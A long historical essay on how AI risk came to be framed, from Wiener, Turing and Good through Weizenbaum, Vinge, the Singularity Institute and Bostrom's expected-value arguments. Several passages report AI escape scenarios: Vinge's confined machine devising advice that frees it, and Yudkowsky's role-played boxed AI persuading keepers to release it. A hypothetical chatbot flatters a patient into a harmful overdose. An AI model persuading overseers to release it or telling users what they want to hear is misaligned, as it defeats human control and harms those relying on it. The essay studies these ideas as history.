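# How AI risk came to be framed, funded and debated: a genealogy

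## What it means to trace the history of a risk

AI risk is a loose name for the harms that people fear from artificial intelligence. These range from faults in products already on sale, such as hiring software that marks down women, to machines escaping human control and killing everyone. The fear of that last outcome is about as old as the computer. For decades it was the concern of a few scientists and many novelists. Since about 2000, research institutes, donors and company departments have taken it up, and more recently governments have addressed it in laws and summits. To explain this change, a history has to cover who described the danger, who paid them, who described it differently, and what governments did with the descriptions.

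Two warnings, sixty-three years apart, show why this needs explaining. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, that learning machines may develop strategies their programmers did not foresee, faster than the programmers can follow. He imagined a machine that plans wars by playing war games. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything else, including the country's survival. *Norbert Wiener's paper “Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation”*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reprints this passage because its writer saw a strong overlap with the forum's discussions of AI risk.

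Wiener's article prompted some debate but did not lead to any institute, grant programme or law. In May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives signed a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and within six months the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety. The later warning went further than Wiener's, since it spoke of extinction and he wrote of one nation's survival, but he had roughly anticipated any argument it contained. So the content of the warning alone cannot explain the response.

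Machines played checkers in 1960 and wrote essays in 2023, and that change must be a large part of the answer. It can't be all of it, because the first organisations devoted to the danger appeared around 2000, some twenty years before ChatGPT, and because more capable machines don't explain why the sentence was about extinction rather than fraud or unemployment. We need a longer history because two cases aren't enough to separate the influence of better machines from that of better-organised people.

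### Fields, movements and terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this sense in 2002. The definition covers a global tyranny that could never end, but not a plague that killed a billion people and left the survivors able to rebuild.

Most research on AI risk falls into two fields, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety developed around preventing accidents and loss of control in advanced AI, and much of it concerns alignment, or getting a system to pursue what people intend. AI ethics studies systems already in use, focusing on bias, accountability, labour, surveillance and concentrated power.

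The boundary between the two fields is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) begin with the simplest definition: research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They think many safety researchers would accept this if asked, yet in practice often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal and reserve the name for work on catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the simple definition. A historian need not adopt it to use their reason for caring about the word, which is that a field's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with, and who counts as an expert when a government asks for advice.

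Several movements span the two fields. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Longtermism, a view many in EA share, holds that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. On this view, extinction is exceptionally bad because it would prevent all later generations from existing. The rationalist community formed online around LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members try to reason better by thinking in probabilities and correcting for known biases. Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and regard restraint as the greater danger. The first three movements overlap considerably in membership and funding, though many safety researchers belong to none of them.

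The terms used for the technology also affect policy. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, one of two reviews of this literature by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It sorts them by whether they describe the system's form, the route to building it, its effect on society or its dangerous capabilities. Maas cites a finding by Krafft and colleagues that AI researchers tend to define AI by technical function, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance, which may incline policy towards future threats. A poorly chosen term can also undermine a law. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

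The companion review, *Advanced AI governance*, sorts research into work on the problem, work on the available options, and proposals. Maas estimates that it captures at best about 70% of the work on many of these questions, and finds more organised writing on what the problem is than on concrete measures. Both reviews describe the field at one date, so they are good evidence of which terms and proposals existed but much weaker evidence of why some prevailed.

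The proposals in the second review range from safety practices inside companies to licensing and permanent bans on development. A proposal's inclusion in the review doesn't mean it falls within the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can support at a given time without seeming extreme. The window is named after Joseph Overton, who worked at a Michigan think tank in the 1990s. Researchers can publish almost anything, so to find the window's edges we have to look at what officeholders propose and whether doing so hurts them politically.

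### Genealogy

A genealogy, as used here, is a history of how contingent events and choices produced something now taken for granted. The method comes from Friedrich Nietzsche's writing on morality, by way of the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *Nietzsche, Genealogy, History*, Foucault (1977) contrasts it with the search for an origin, which assumes that a thing was complete and pure from the start and only had to unfold. Punishment, one of his examples, has at different times served to take revenge, exclude an aggressor, compensate victims and create fear. A historian who interprets this past through punishment's present purpose will wrongly conclude that someone planned the result.

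Foucault studies descent and emergence instead of looking for a single origin. Descent is the set of unrelated beginnings behind a thing, including the errors and "faulty calculations" that happened to produce something people now value. Emergence is the moment when it arrives, always through a struggle between opposed forces. A historian who applies this to AI risk looks for separate strands (science fiction, cybernetics, the philosophy of extinction, a few donors' convictions) and for the contests over money and authority in which somebody tied them together, rather than crediting Wiener with an idea that later institutes carried out. Foucault also wants a record of the moments when a thing could have happened and did not. His example is Plato, who at Syracuse "did not become Mohammed", and 1960 is a similar moment for AI risk.

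A weakness of this method is that a historian who looks for contingency will always find some, because every event has accidents behind it. To show that the outcome was contingent, and not just the route to it, the historian has to compare that route with others. If people with different donors, training and politics kept arriving at the same worry independently, the accidents of any one route would matter much less.

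In his last years Foucault gave the approach a narrower object. *Fearless Speech*, six lectures he gave at Berkeley in 1983, distinguishes the history of ideas, which follows a notion from its birth, from the history of thought, which asks how people became anxious about something they had previously left undiscussed. He called this change problematization, the process by which a state of affairs comes to be treated as a particular kind of problem that calls for particular remedies. *On Problematization*, an essay on these late remarks, quotes an interview that bears directly on the gap between 1960 and 2023. In it, Foucault says that social, economic or political difficulties can be at work for a very long time before anyone treats them as a problem. When people do respond, the difficulty does not dictate the response, and the responses may contradict each other.

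He added that opposed solutions often share one way of posing the problem. This is useful for understanding the AI debate, because those who want to halt development and those who want to speed it up mostly agree that AI will soon be powerful enough to remake the world. Someone who doubts that premise disagrees with both and can have trouble getting either to listen.

Some genealogies weaken the reader's confidence in a belief by debunking it. Saar (2002), in *Genealogy and Subjectivity*, describes Nietzsche's way of historicizing with critical intent as "demystifying, denaturalizing, and desubstantializing". Whether such a history removes a belief's justification depends on whether the causes it uncovers would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

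Other genealogies vindicate the belief or value they explain. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small society whose members need to pool what they know, and used that need to explain why they value accuracy and sincerity. Learning this story gives a reader no reason to care less about truthfulness. A vindicating history of AI risk would show that people became worried because they had noticed something true about machines that pursue goals.

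In *Genealogy as Critique* (2013), Colin Koopman defends a third kind of genealogy, which problematizes. It examines which difficulties the belief answered and what has since become hard to think, without judging for or against the belief. *On Problematization* reports that Koopman uses "problematization" for both the thing studied and the critic's act of questioning things. The essay questions the second use because critics then tend to show that a problem has a history and stop there, as if everyone had believed it had none.

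### What constructivism claims

Constructivism is the view that shared ideas, institutions and practices shape what counts as a problem. It does not imply that the danger is unreal. Foucault said that studying how madness or crime became a problem "is not a way of denying the reality of such phenomena". He saw a problematization as an answer to a real situation, though nobody could have inferred the answer from the situation.

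Far more people die in traffic each year than in terrorist attacks, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the study of security, observes, yet governments have responded to terrorism with mass surveillance and war. The number of deaths can't explain this difference, so the response needs an explanation of its own. This doesn't mean that terrorism is harmless or that governments have their priorities wrong, since terrorists plan and escalate and car accidents don't. A lack of response needs explaining too. If the alarm about AI in 2023 had social causes, the calm in 1960 did too, and a history that explains only the alarm implicitly takes a side.

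In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, the sociologist Vassilis Galanos applies this outlook to AI, using a method from the sociology of technology. The method involves listing the groups with a stake in a technology, recording what it means to each, and tracing how one meaning comes to seem settled. The groups here range from believers in a coming technological singularity to people worried about jobs. Galanos credits Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had little or no experience of programming AI, with popularising doomsday scenarios and influencing policy debate between 2014 and 2018. Galanos then discusses Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Researchers in that field had long avoided the label "AI", partly for fear of unrealistic expectations. Hinton took up the label again and became a prominent commentator on existential risk.

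This history is more about expertise and reputation than grants and careers. It explains why the worry spread, but offers little evidence of whether it was justified. Hawking's and Musk's lack of experience in AI research, for example, would be a poor argument against their claim, because Hinton has that experience and makes the same claim.

### Four tools, and what would count against each

The first tool is a set of questions. The political theorist Carol Bacchi starts from the observation that every policy contains a diagnosis: a government that pays for coding classes has implied that the unemployed lack skills, and not that employers lack vacancies. She calls her method "What's the problem represented to be?", and it asks, in paraphrase:

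1. What does this policy take the problem to be?
2. Which assumptions lie underneath?
3. How did this way of seeing the problem come about?
4. What does it leave unquestioned, and could one think about the problem differently?
5. What effects does it have, and on whom?
6. Where and how have people spread and defended it, and how might others challenge it?

Bacchi offers this as a way of reading policy, but people often use it to explain why a policy was adopted. Such an explanation can be wrong. The analyst may claim that the documents are silent on an issue they discuss at length. Or officials may have chosen the remedy first and found a problem to fit it later, in which case their diagnosis of the problem doesn't explain why they adopted the policy.

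Peter Haas's 1992 concept of the epistemic community was a causal theory from the start. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, tests of valid knowledge, and a policy aim. In his account, governments turn to such a network when a technical problem leaves them uncertain, and its members then acquire posts and narrow the policy options. Haas had already found this pattern in the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where governments became more willing to act once marine scientists had established themselves in their ministries. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues have since applied the idea to AI safety. The explanation is weaker if the experts disagreed about causes, if ministers had decided before they asked, or if countries where the network had no access adopted the same policy at the same time.

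Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim study a larger unit, often a whole nation. A sociotechnical imaginary is a collectively held picture of a desirable or feared technological future that guides present decisions. Institutions have to sustain it, and people have to act it out in public, in budgets and ceremonies as well as speeches. A vision found only in a few books and one subculture is not yet an imaginary. In 2009 they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as the body that keeps a dangerous technology contained, while South Korean officials presented the atom as a means of national development. If two countries with opposite pictures of the future pass the same law, something other than those pictures produced it.

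Securitization, the last of the four, comes from the work of Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde in the 1990s. In Critical Legal Thinking's account, it begins when an actor, usually someone in authority, declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object, the thing to be saved, such as a state, an economy or a species. If an audience accepts the claim, that acceptance licenses exceptional measures outside normal rules and procedures. The declaration alone is only a "securitizing move". No securitization has taken place if the audience doesn't accept the claim, or if the legislature handles the matter by its ordinary procedures.

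The test is clear in theory but hard to apply. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the theory and its applications, finds that the audience is one of the theory's least developed parts. Policy change could serve as a sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, and no one has settled how much change is enough. It is also unclear which audience matters. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but still won the vote in Parliament. The review recommends looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent gives the actor power to proceed. Until scholars agree on such criteria, it warns, they will struggle to show that one explanation is better than another. This serious limit applies to any claim that somebody has securitized AI.

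### One incident, four descriptions

Suppose a man on blood thinners misses a dose and asks a chatbot whether he should take two the next day. The chatbot tells him, in a confident and friendly tone, that he should. He does, and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. People will agree on these facts but dispute the frame, which is the way of describing an event that selects a cause, a culprit and a remedy.

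A lawyer may treat the harm as the result of a product defect. On this view, the company sold something unsafe, so it should pay damages, add warnings and test more before release. This gives the victim someone to sue and the company a reason to take care. But courts deal with injuries one at a time, after they happen, and they consider what the product was for, which is hard to say when it answers questions about anything. Product liability also does little about harms that are spread too thinly for anyone to sue.

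Someone from AI ethics is more likely to see a failure of accountability, and to ask who decided to let patients use this system, whom they consulted, and to whom they must answer. The remedies are audits, disclosure, a regulator with power to take the product off the market, and perhaps a rule that keeps such systems out of medicine. This description includes the people who made the decision and the people who suffer the consequences. It leaves out whether anyone knows how to make the system reliable, which matters because an audit can find a fault that no engineer can repair.

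To an alignment researcher, the same answer may look like a small case of a general problem. Human raters preferred agreeable, confident replies during training, so the system learned to produce those when its designers wanted good advice. The remedy, on this view, is research into training methods, with tests for such faults before release. This description blames a technique and draws attention away from the company that chose to sell the result, and from the question of why the man had no pharmacist to ring. It also makes the event more significant, because if the fault is general, a more capable system with more power could do far worse than put one man in hospital.

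An accelerationist draws the opposite lesson, that the model was not good enough and a better one would have known the rule about missed doses. On this view, the remedy is more computing power, more data and fewer obstacles, and every month of delay harms people who can't get to a doctor. The harm from delay is real, and the other three descriptions tend to omit it. But the accelerationist's description doesn't cover the harm done in the meantime, who suffers it, or the possibility that a better model may make rarer mistakes that are harder to notice.

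All four descriptions can be true at once, and they naturally appeal to courts, regulators, research funders and companies, respectively. But evidence can show that some are better than others. If the model gives the correct rule when asked neutrally and the wrong one when the user sounds eager to take two tablets, it had the knowledge, which favors the alignment description over the accelerationist one. If newer models stop making the mistake without any change in how companies train them to please, that favors the accelerationist description over the alignment one. If the company's own testers had reported the fault and managers released the product anyway, the first two descriptions explain more than either of the others.

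Nobody in the example has yet made a securitizing move. Someone would make one by extending the alignment description to claim that the same fault in a stronger system threatens humanity's survival and that ordinary product law is too slow to stop it. The referent object would then be humanity instead of a patient, and the remedies under discussion could include a halt to development, even though the hospital records had not changed.

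## Early warnings, 1948 to 1976

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing spoke on a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued that machines could learn to think and would then soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, and referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose people have destroyed their machines for fear of this.

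Turing proposed no remedy and asked nobody to act. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another broadcast from that year, in which he mentioned keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and added that we should still feel greatly humbled as a species. He predicted that the danger, if it came at all, would come within a thousand years.

The people who answered Turing mostly disputed whether machines could think, and said little about control. Goncalves (2020), a thesis on Turing and his opponents, says readers may see the future Turing predicted as a dystopia just as much as a utopia. But *Can Machines Think*, a philosopher's contribution to the same dispute, observes that people usually think of a machine as something that "lacks consciousness, intelligence and will". Anyone who accepts that description has no reason to worry about machines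 taking over.

### Wiener, Samuel and the machine's purpose

Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the science of control by feedback, grew out of his wartime work on anti-aircraft guns, according to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. After the war Wiener decided that he owed the public a warning, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his resolve to turn from the greatest secrecy to "the greatest publicity".

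Norbert Wiener at first warned mainly about jobs. In a passage from *Cybernetics* (1948), online as Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he judged union officials unprepared for questions about the existence of labour. The following year he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory work.

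His 1960 article in *Science* went further, and it rests on two claims. The first concerns machines that outpace their programmers. Wiener argued that to avert a disaster, we need both a way to stop such a machine and the knowledge, in time, that we should stop it. He compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because the brain receives no signals about the body's position.

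Wiener's second claim is that a machine carries out the purpose put into it, which may differ from the one we intended. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, he may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere once a machine has started, we must be quite sure we have put in the purpose we really desire.

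He called this a moral problem and compared it to slavery. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but he argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. As a remedy, he asked scientists to imagine where their work might lead and to give up the assumption that faster progress is always better. He did not say how an engineer might check a machine's purpose before switching it on.

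Wiener's best evidence was a checkers program at IBM that could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after ten to twenty hours of play. Four months later, Samuel published a refutation in the same journal. A machine "does not possess a will", he wrote in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes*, and unless it malfunctions, only what people have put in comes out. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. To believe otherwise, he said, is to believe in magic or to deny that people have free will.

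Much of this does not answer Wiener. His bottle factory has no will and does only what its owner told it to do. Wiener also expected trouble from the subsidiary intentions Samuel described, and the ruinous policy of Wiener's war-planning machine would be one of them. And a programmer can give an instruction and still learn its results too late. Samuel did have a good answer to the comparison of machines with slaves, because slaves have wishes of their own. He also had a point about blame, which he made more openly in comments he drafted two decades later. In them, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

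Those comments concern an earlier paper in which Wiener himself had denied that machines threaten us with an independent will. He wrote that the danger was "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought that conclusion still valid. So the two men roughly agreed that the fault would lie in human instructions, but disagreed about how much harm it could do. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

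### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made his best-known argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that someone spends perhaps $100 million to build a machine good enough to design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow and people would no longer need to work. The result could be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

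The better-known version is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In outline, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
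5. So the first such machine is the last invention we need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The third step follows from the first two. The fourth needs a further premise, that improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first redesign adds ten units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then never reaches twenty, however many redesigns there are. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered whether there was a "ceiling" on machine intelligence and thought there probably wasn't one. In a note he wondered whether a very large brain might become unbalanced, as businesses and countries can when they grow too big.

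Good's argument also depends on someone building the first machine. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because people already make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably get an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This is a guess about engineering that the numbered steps don't support.

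The proviso in the last step contains the whole problem of control, and Good's treatment of it is circular, because we could rely on a machine's advice about how to control it only if it were already docile. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* prints the sentence about the last invention without the proviso, which makes him sound more confident than he was.

Good saw the problem mostly as one of engineering. He also thought the danger came partly from delay, and he opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. To estimate the machine's value, he borrowed a figure of at least £100,000 million for the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world and multiplied it by a million, "although the sign is uncertain". His premises led him to recommend building the machine soon, but other people later used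 them to argue for caution.

In the 1962 essay he also proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he thought, the two machines might meet at a summit and decide to join together. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

### Weizenbaum and tasks that need wisdom

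Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that the main question was what machines would be able to do. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing a patient's typed statements as questions. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He was more disturbed that some psychiatrists thought such programs could one day treat hundreds of patients an hour.

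In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that some tasks should stay with people even if a computer could perform them. He distinguished deciding, which can be computed, from choosing, which draws on what a person has learned by living among other people. Judges passing sentence and therapists both have to choose. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

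Weizenbaum described two kinds of project to avoid. One puts a computer in place of a human relationship that depends on respect, understanding and love. The other has side effects that we can't reverse or fully foresee. His example was automatic speech recognition, then a military research project, which he thought would make it cheap for governments to listen to telephone calls. He also applied Wiener's point about speed to institutions. Governments already relied on huge programs that teams had patched for years and nobody still understood, and officials who followed the output could avoid responsibility for it. In Vietnam, he wrote, officers had in effect let computers choose which hamlets to bomb.

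Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) treated handing decisions to computers as a moral problem with a political side, and its remedy was refusal, mainly by the scientists themselves. John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, replied in a review called "An Unreasonable Book". He found the book moralistic and incoherent, and warned that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse. The charge of vagueness is fair, because a hospital can't use "wisdom" to decide which programs to buy. But McCarthy's objection doesn't answer Weizenbaum's central claim that a good enough machine would not settle who ought to make a decision. Researchers in AI ethics later asked much the same question about courts and welfare offices.

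### Why no policy problem followed

By 1965, scientists had argued in public that machines might take control, pursue a purpose nobody intended, and improve themselves far beyond us. No donor had paid anyone to say so. Wiener was a professor at MIT, and Good worked for the Royal Naval Scientific Service when he gave his 1958 lecture. Later donors therefore can't have invented these arguments, although they may have decided how many people heard them. Nobody yet had a research programme for giving a machine the right aims, and nobody had tied the danger to a theory about the value of future generations.

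No government treated these warnings as a problem that needed a policy, either. Four circumstances probably contributed. Each is documented, but how much each one mattered is mostly conjecture.

Military agencies paid for much of the early research. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, created in 1958, became the main supporter of AI laboratories at American universities in the 1960s, and Britain's universities relied on state research councils. The careers of the people who raised the alarm suggest that the military did not discourage talk of danger. Good was on a navy's payroll when he spoke of extermination, and Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA on a computer system that the Pentagon had funded. Military funding more plausibly limited such talk indirectly, because an agency that buys useful machines creates jobs for people who build them but none for people who study how they might go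 wrong.

The machines also could do very little. In 1959 Good reported that the perceptron, an early neural network, seemed able to tell shapes on the left of its field of view from shapes on the right, and that "there was a rumour" it could distinguish squares from circles. When the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the British government's research council in 1973, he found so few results for the money spent that funding fell sharply. An official who set the warnings aside therefore had good reason to doubt Good's date of 1978, and would have been right. The machines' limits explain the neglect of Good better than the neglect of Wiener, whose example of a factory owner going bankrupt did not require an intelligent machine.

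People worried about machines in these years, but mainly about their effect on jobs. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes automation as a hot topic among journalists, social scientists and policymakers. In 1964 thirty-four prominent Americans signed *The Triple Revolution*, a statement mainly about automation and unemployment. More than five hundred newspapers and magazines discussed it within about a year, according to Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*. Even Good's essay on a world machine was followed, in the same book, by a note on automation from Oliver Selfridge, another AI pioneer. Selfridge called automation a pressing problem and proposed paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their pay to have a job.

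The jobs worry had large organisations behind it. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes how the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, campaigned for a thirty-hour week at forty hours' pay. Reuther bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace men with machines, and later pressed for federal retraining. Unions had members, money and a place in negotiations. But the machines that threatened their members were already in the factories, so we can't tell from the comparison whether organisation or visible harm made the difference.

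Nuclear war was the other competing worry, and it overlapped with worries about machines. In 1960 Wiener thought that automatic devices were "probably already in use" in push-button warfare, and he expected learning machines to follow. That October the American radar at Thule in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. The novel *Colossus* (1966), which Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline of ideas about AI risk, told a story about a military race for machine superintelligence. Governments did act on nuclear command. The United States began fitting coded locks to its weapons, and in 1963 it agreed with the Soviet Union on a hotline between the two capitals. These measures dealt with accidents and misunderstandings between states. Defence ministries and arms-control negotiators were responsible for them, and did not need a separate subject called AI risk. It is unclear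 whether any of those officials had read Wiener.

The fear that machines would overpower their makers was associated mainly with fiction. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) introduced it to readers of *Fortune* through the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. Good complained in 1965 that people seldom discussed the intelligence explosion outside science fiction. This association may have made the idea harder for civil servants to take seriously, though that is conjecture.

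The lack of an organisation is the best documented of the four gaps, because Good noticed it himself. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he again predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and suggested that somebody start an association to deal with the dangers, but nobody did so for thirty years.

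## The first organisations, 1993 to 2013

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, took up Good's intelligence explosion in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He called the event the Singularity because he thought nobody could foresee what would follow it.

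Vinge considered two remedies and rejected both. People might confine the machine and only talk to it. But if it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have years of its own time to devise helpful-sounding advice that would also set it free. Governments might forbid the research, but he thought this would only ensure that somebody else built the machine first, because the economic and military advantages were so large. He asserted this second point more than he argued for it. Anyone who accepts both points can do little except try to influence what kind of mind people build, and most of those who took up his warning tried to do that.

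### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

Some of Vinge's keenest readers were Extropians, a mostly Californian group that formed around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Bell launched in 1988. They were early organised transhumanists, people who want to radically enhance human bodies and minds with technology. They wanted technology to remove every limit on human life, including death, and mostly looked forward to superhuman machines. Most of them distrusted governments. Their email list opened in 1991, and its members came to include Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, and Yudkowsky, then a self-taught teenager.

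In the early 2000s Yudkowsky ran his own mailing list, SL4. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how much technological change a person can contemplate calmly. Virtual reality was near the bottom of the scale and the Singularity was at the top. Members were expected to be comfortable with the top level already, which spared them arguments about whether such things were possible but also excluded most of the people who thought they weren't. In 2002 Yudkowsky used the list to test Vinge's point about confinement. He played an imprisoned AI in typed conversations and persuaded two people to release him, though both had been sure they wouldn't. He kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge what the test showed.

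Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who had made money from an internet business. They meant to build a self-improving AI soon. In autobiographical posts from 2008, Yudkowsky explained why this had seemed safe to him. He had reasoned that a superintelligent mind would know more truths than we do, including what is morally right, and would therefore do what is right. On this view, every day of delay meant deaths that the machine could have prevented.

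Around the time of the founding, he began to worry that such a moral truth might not exist. He started designing what he called Friendly AI, a machine with goals that people could accept, at first as a precaution. While working on it, he came to reject his original argument. He now thought of an intelligent machine as a process that steers the world towards whatever its goals rank highest, and he saw no reason why more intelligence should change those goals. A machine might understand what people mean by "right" and still not act on it. He concluded that the AI he had set out to build could have killed everyone.

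This is one man's account of his own thinking, written years later, but documents from the time fit it. In 2000 he was planning to build AI quickly, and in 2001 he published a long treatise on Friendly AI. The account also counts against the idea that the institute warned about AI because donors paid it to, since its first backers had funded it to build one. The institute still planned to build an AI, but now wanted to build a friendly one before anyone else built another kind.

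Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, observes that discussion since Yudkowsky's treatise has mostly allowed for two outcomes, a friendly superintelligence or a hostile one, depending on its goals. This makes the danger look like a programming problem. Pueyo, an ecologist, imagines that programmers have solved it and that firms in a barely regulated market use the results. Firms that keep more of their output after wages, depreciation, taxes and payments to owners grow faster and displace the rest. Competition would therefore favour machines that push wages and taxes towards the minimum and eventually stop paying the owners too, all without disobeying anyone. Pueyo assumes away both technical limits and political resistance, so the story is a poor forecast, but it describes a danger that Friendly AI would not have prevented.

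Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became the institute's largest early donor. The institute eventually listed about $1.6 million in contributions from his foundation. He also backed the Singularity Summits, public conferences that began in 2006. These sums were small compared with later funding. The institute's whole budget for 2009 was $541,080, a figure that Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, later cited when he criticised the institute.

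### Why extinction came first

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk listed about twenty ways humanity might lose its future, from nuclear war to "badly programmed superintelligence". His example of the latter was a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. He argued that trial and error can't work against such risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the first error. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25%, though he acknowledged that this was a subjective opinion.

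In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It converts the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but with a much more capable machine. Like Good, Bostrom saw a case for building superintelligence early, since it might help with the other dangers.

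None of this shows that extinction deserves more attention than malaria. To argue that, Bostrom used expected value, multiplying how good or bad an outcome is by its probability. His other relevant paper of 2003, *Astronomical Waste*, begins by counting the people who could exist. Our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. At roughly a century per life, each century of delay in settling those stars loses 10²³ possible lives, or about thirty trillion per second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be nearer 10³⁸ lives per century.

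Bostrom reversed this argument for haste by comparing delay with extinction. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to delay settlement by more than decades. Suppose the settled future would last a billion years. A delay of ten million years would remove 1% of its value, and so would one extra percentage point of extinction risk. A utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of ten million years to cut the risk by one point. Accelerationists who care about the distant future can accept the same numbers and disagree only about how much a delay would reduce the risk.

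He gave a more modest calculation in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which leaves out space settlement. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it has room for at least 10¹⁶ more lives. Lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth at least a hundred million lives.

The arithmetic depends on the moral premise that a life which never begins is a loss comparable to a death, which many people reject. Bostrom thought that someone who cares only about people now alive would still want to avoid extinction, but would have more reason to hurry so that those people could live to enjoy the results.

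The other premise is that we should go on multiplying however small the probability gets. A charity that is certain to save a million people then ranks below one with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁶, which is worth ten million lives in expectation. The second charity ranks below any that claims a large enough payoff, however implausible. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. However little you believe him, he can name a number large enough to outweigh your doubt. The ranking of the charities also depends on whether a chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, a difference nobody can measure.

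A common reply is that the risk from AI is not tiny. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a published exchange of calls and emails, Jaan Tallinn put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work people can.) Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, was by then one of the institute's donors. A 10% risk to seven billion living people amounts to 700 million expected deaths, which is alarming even without counting future generations.

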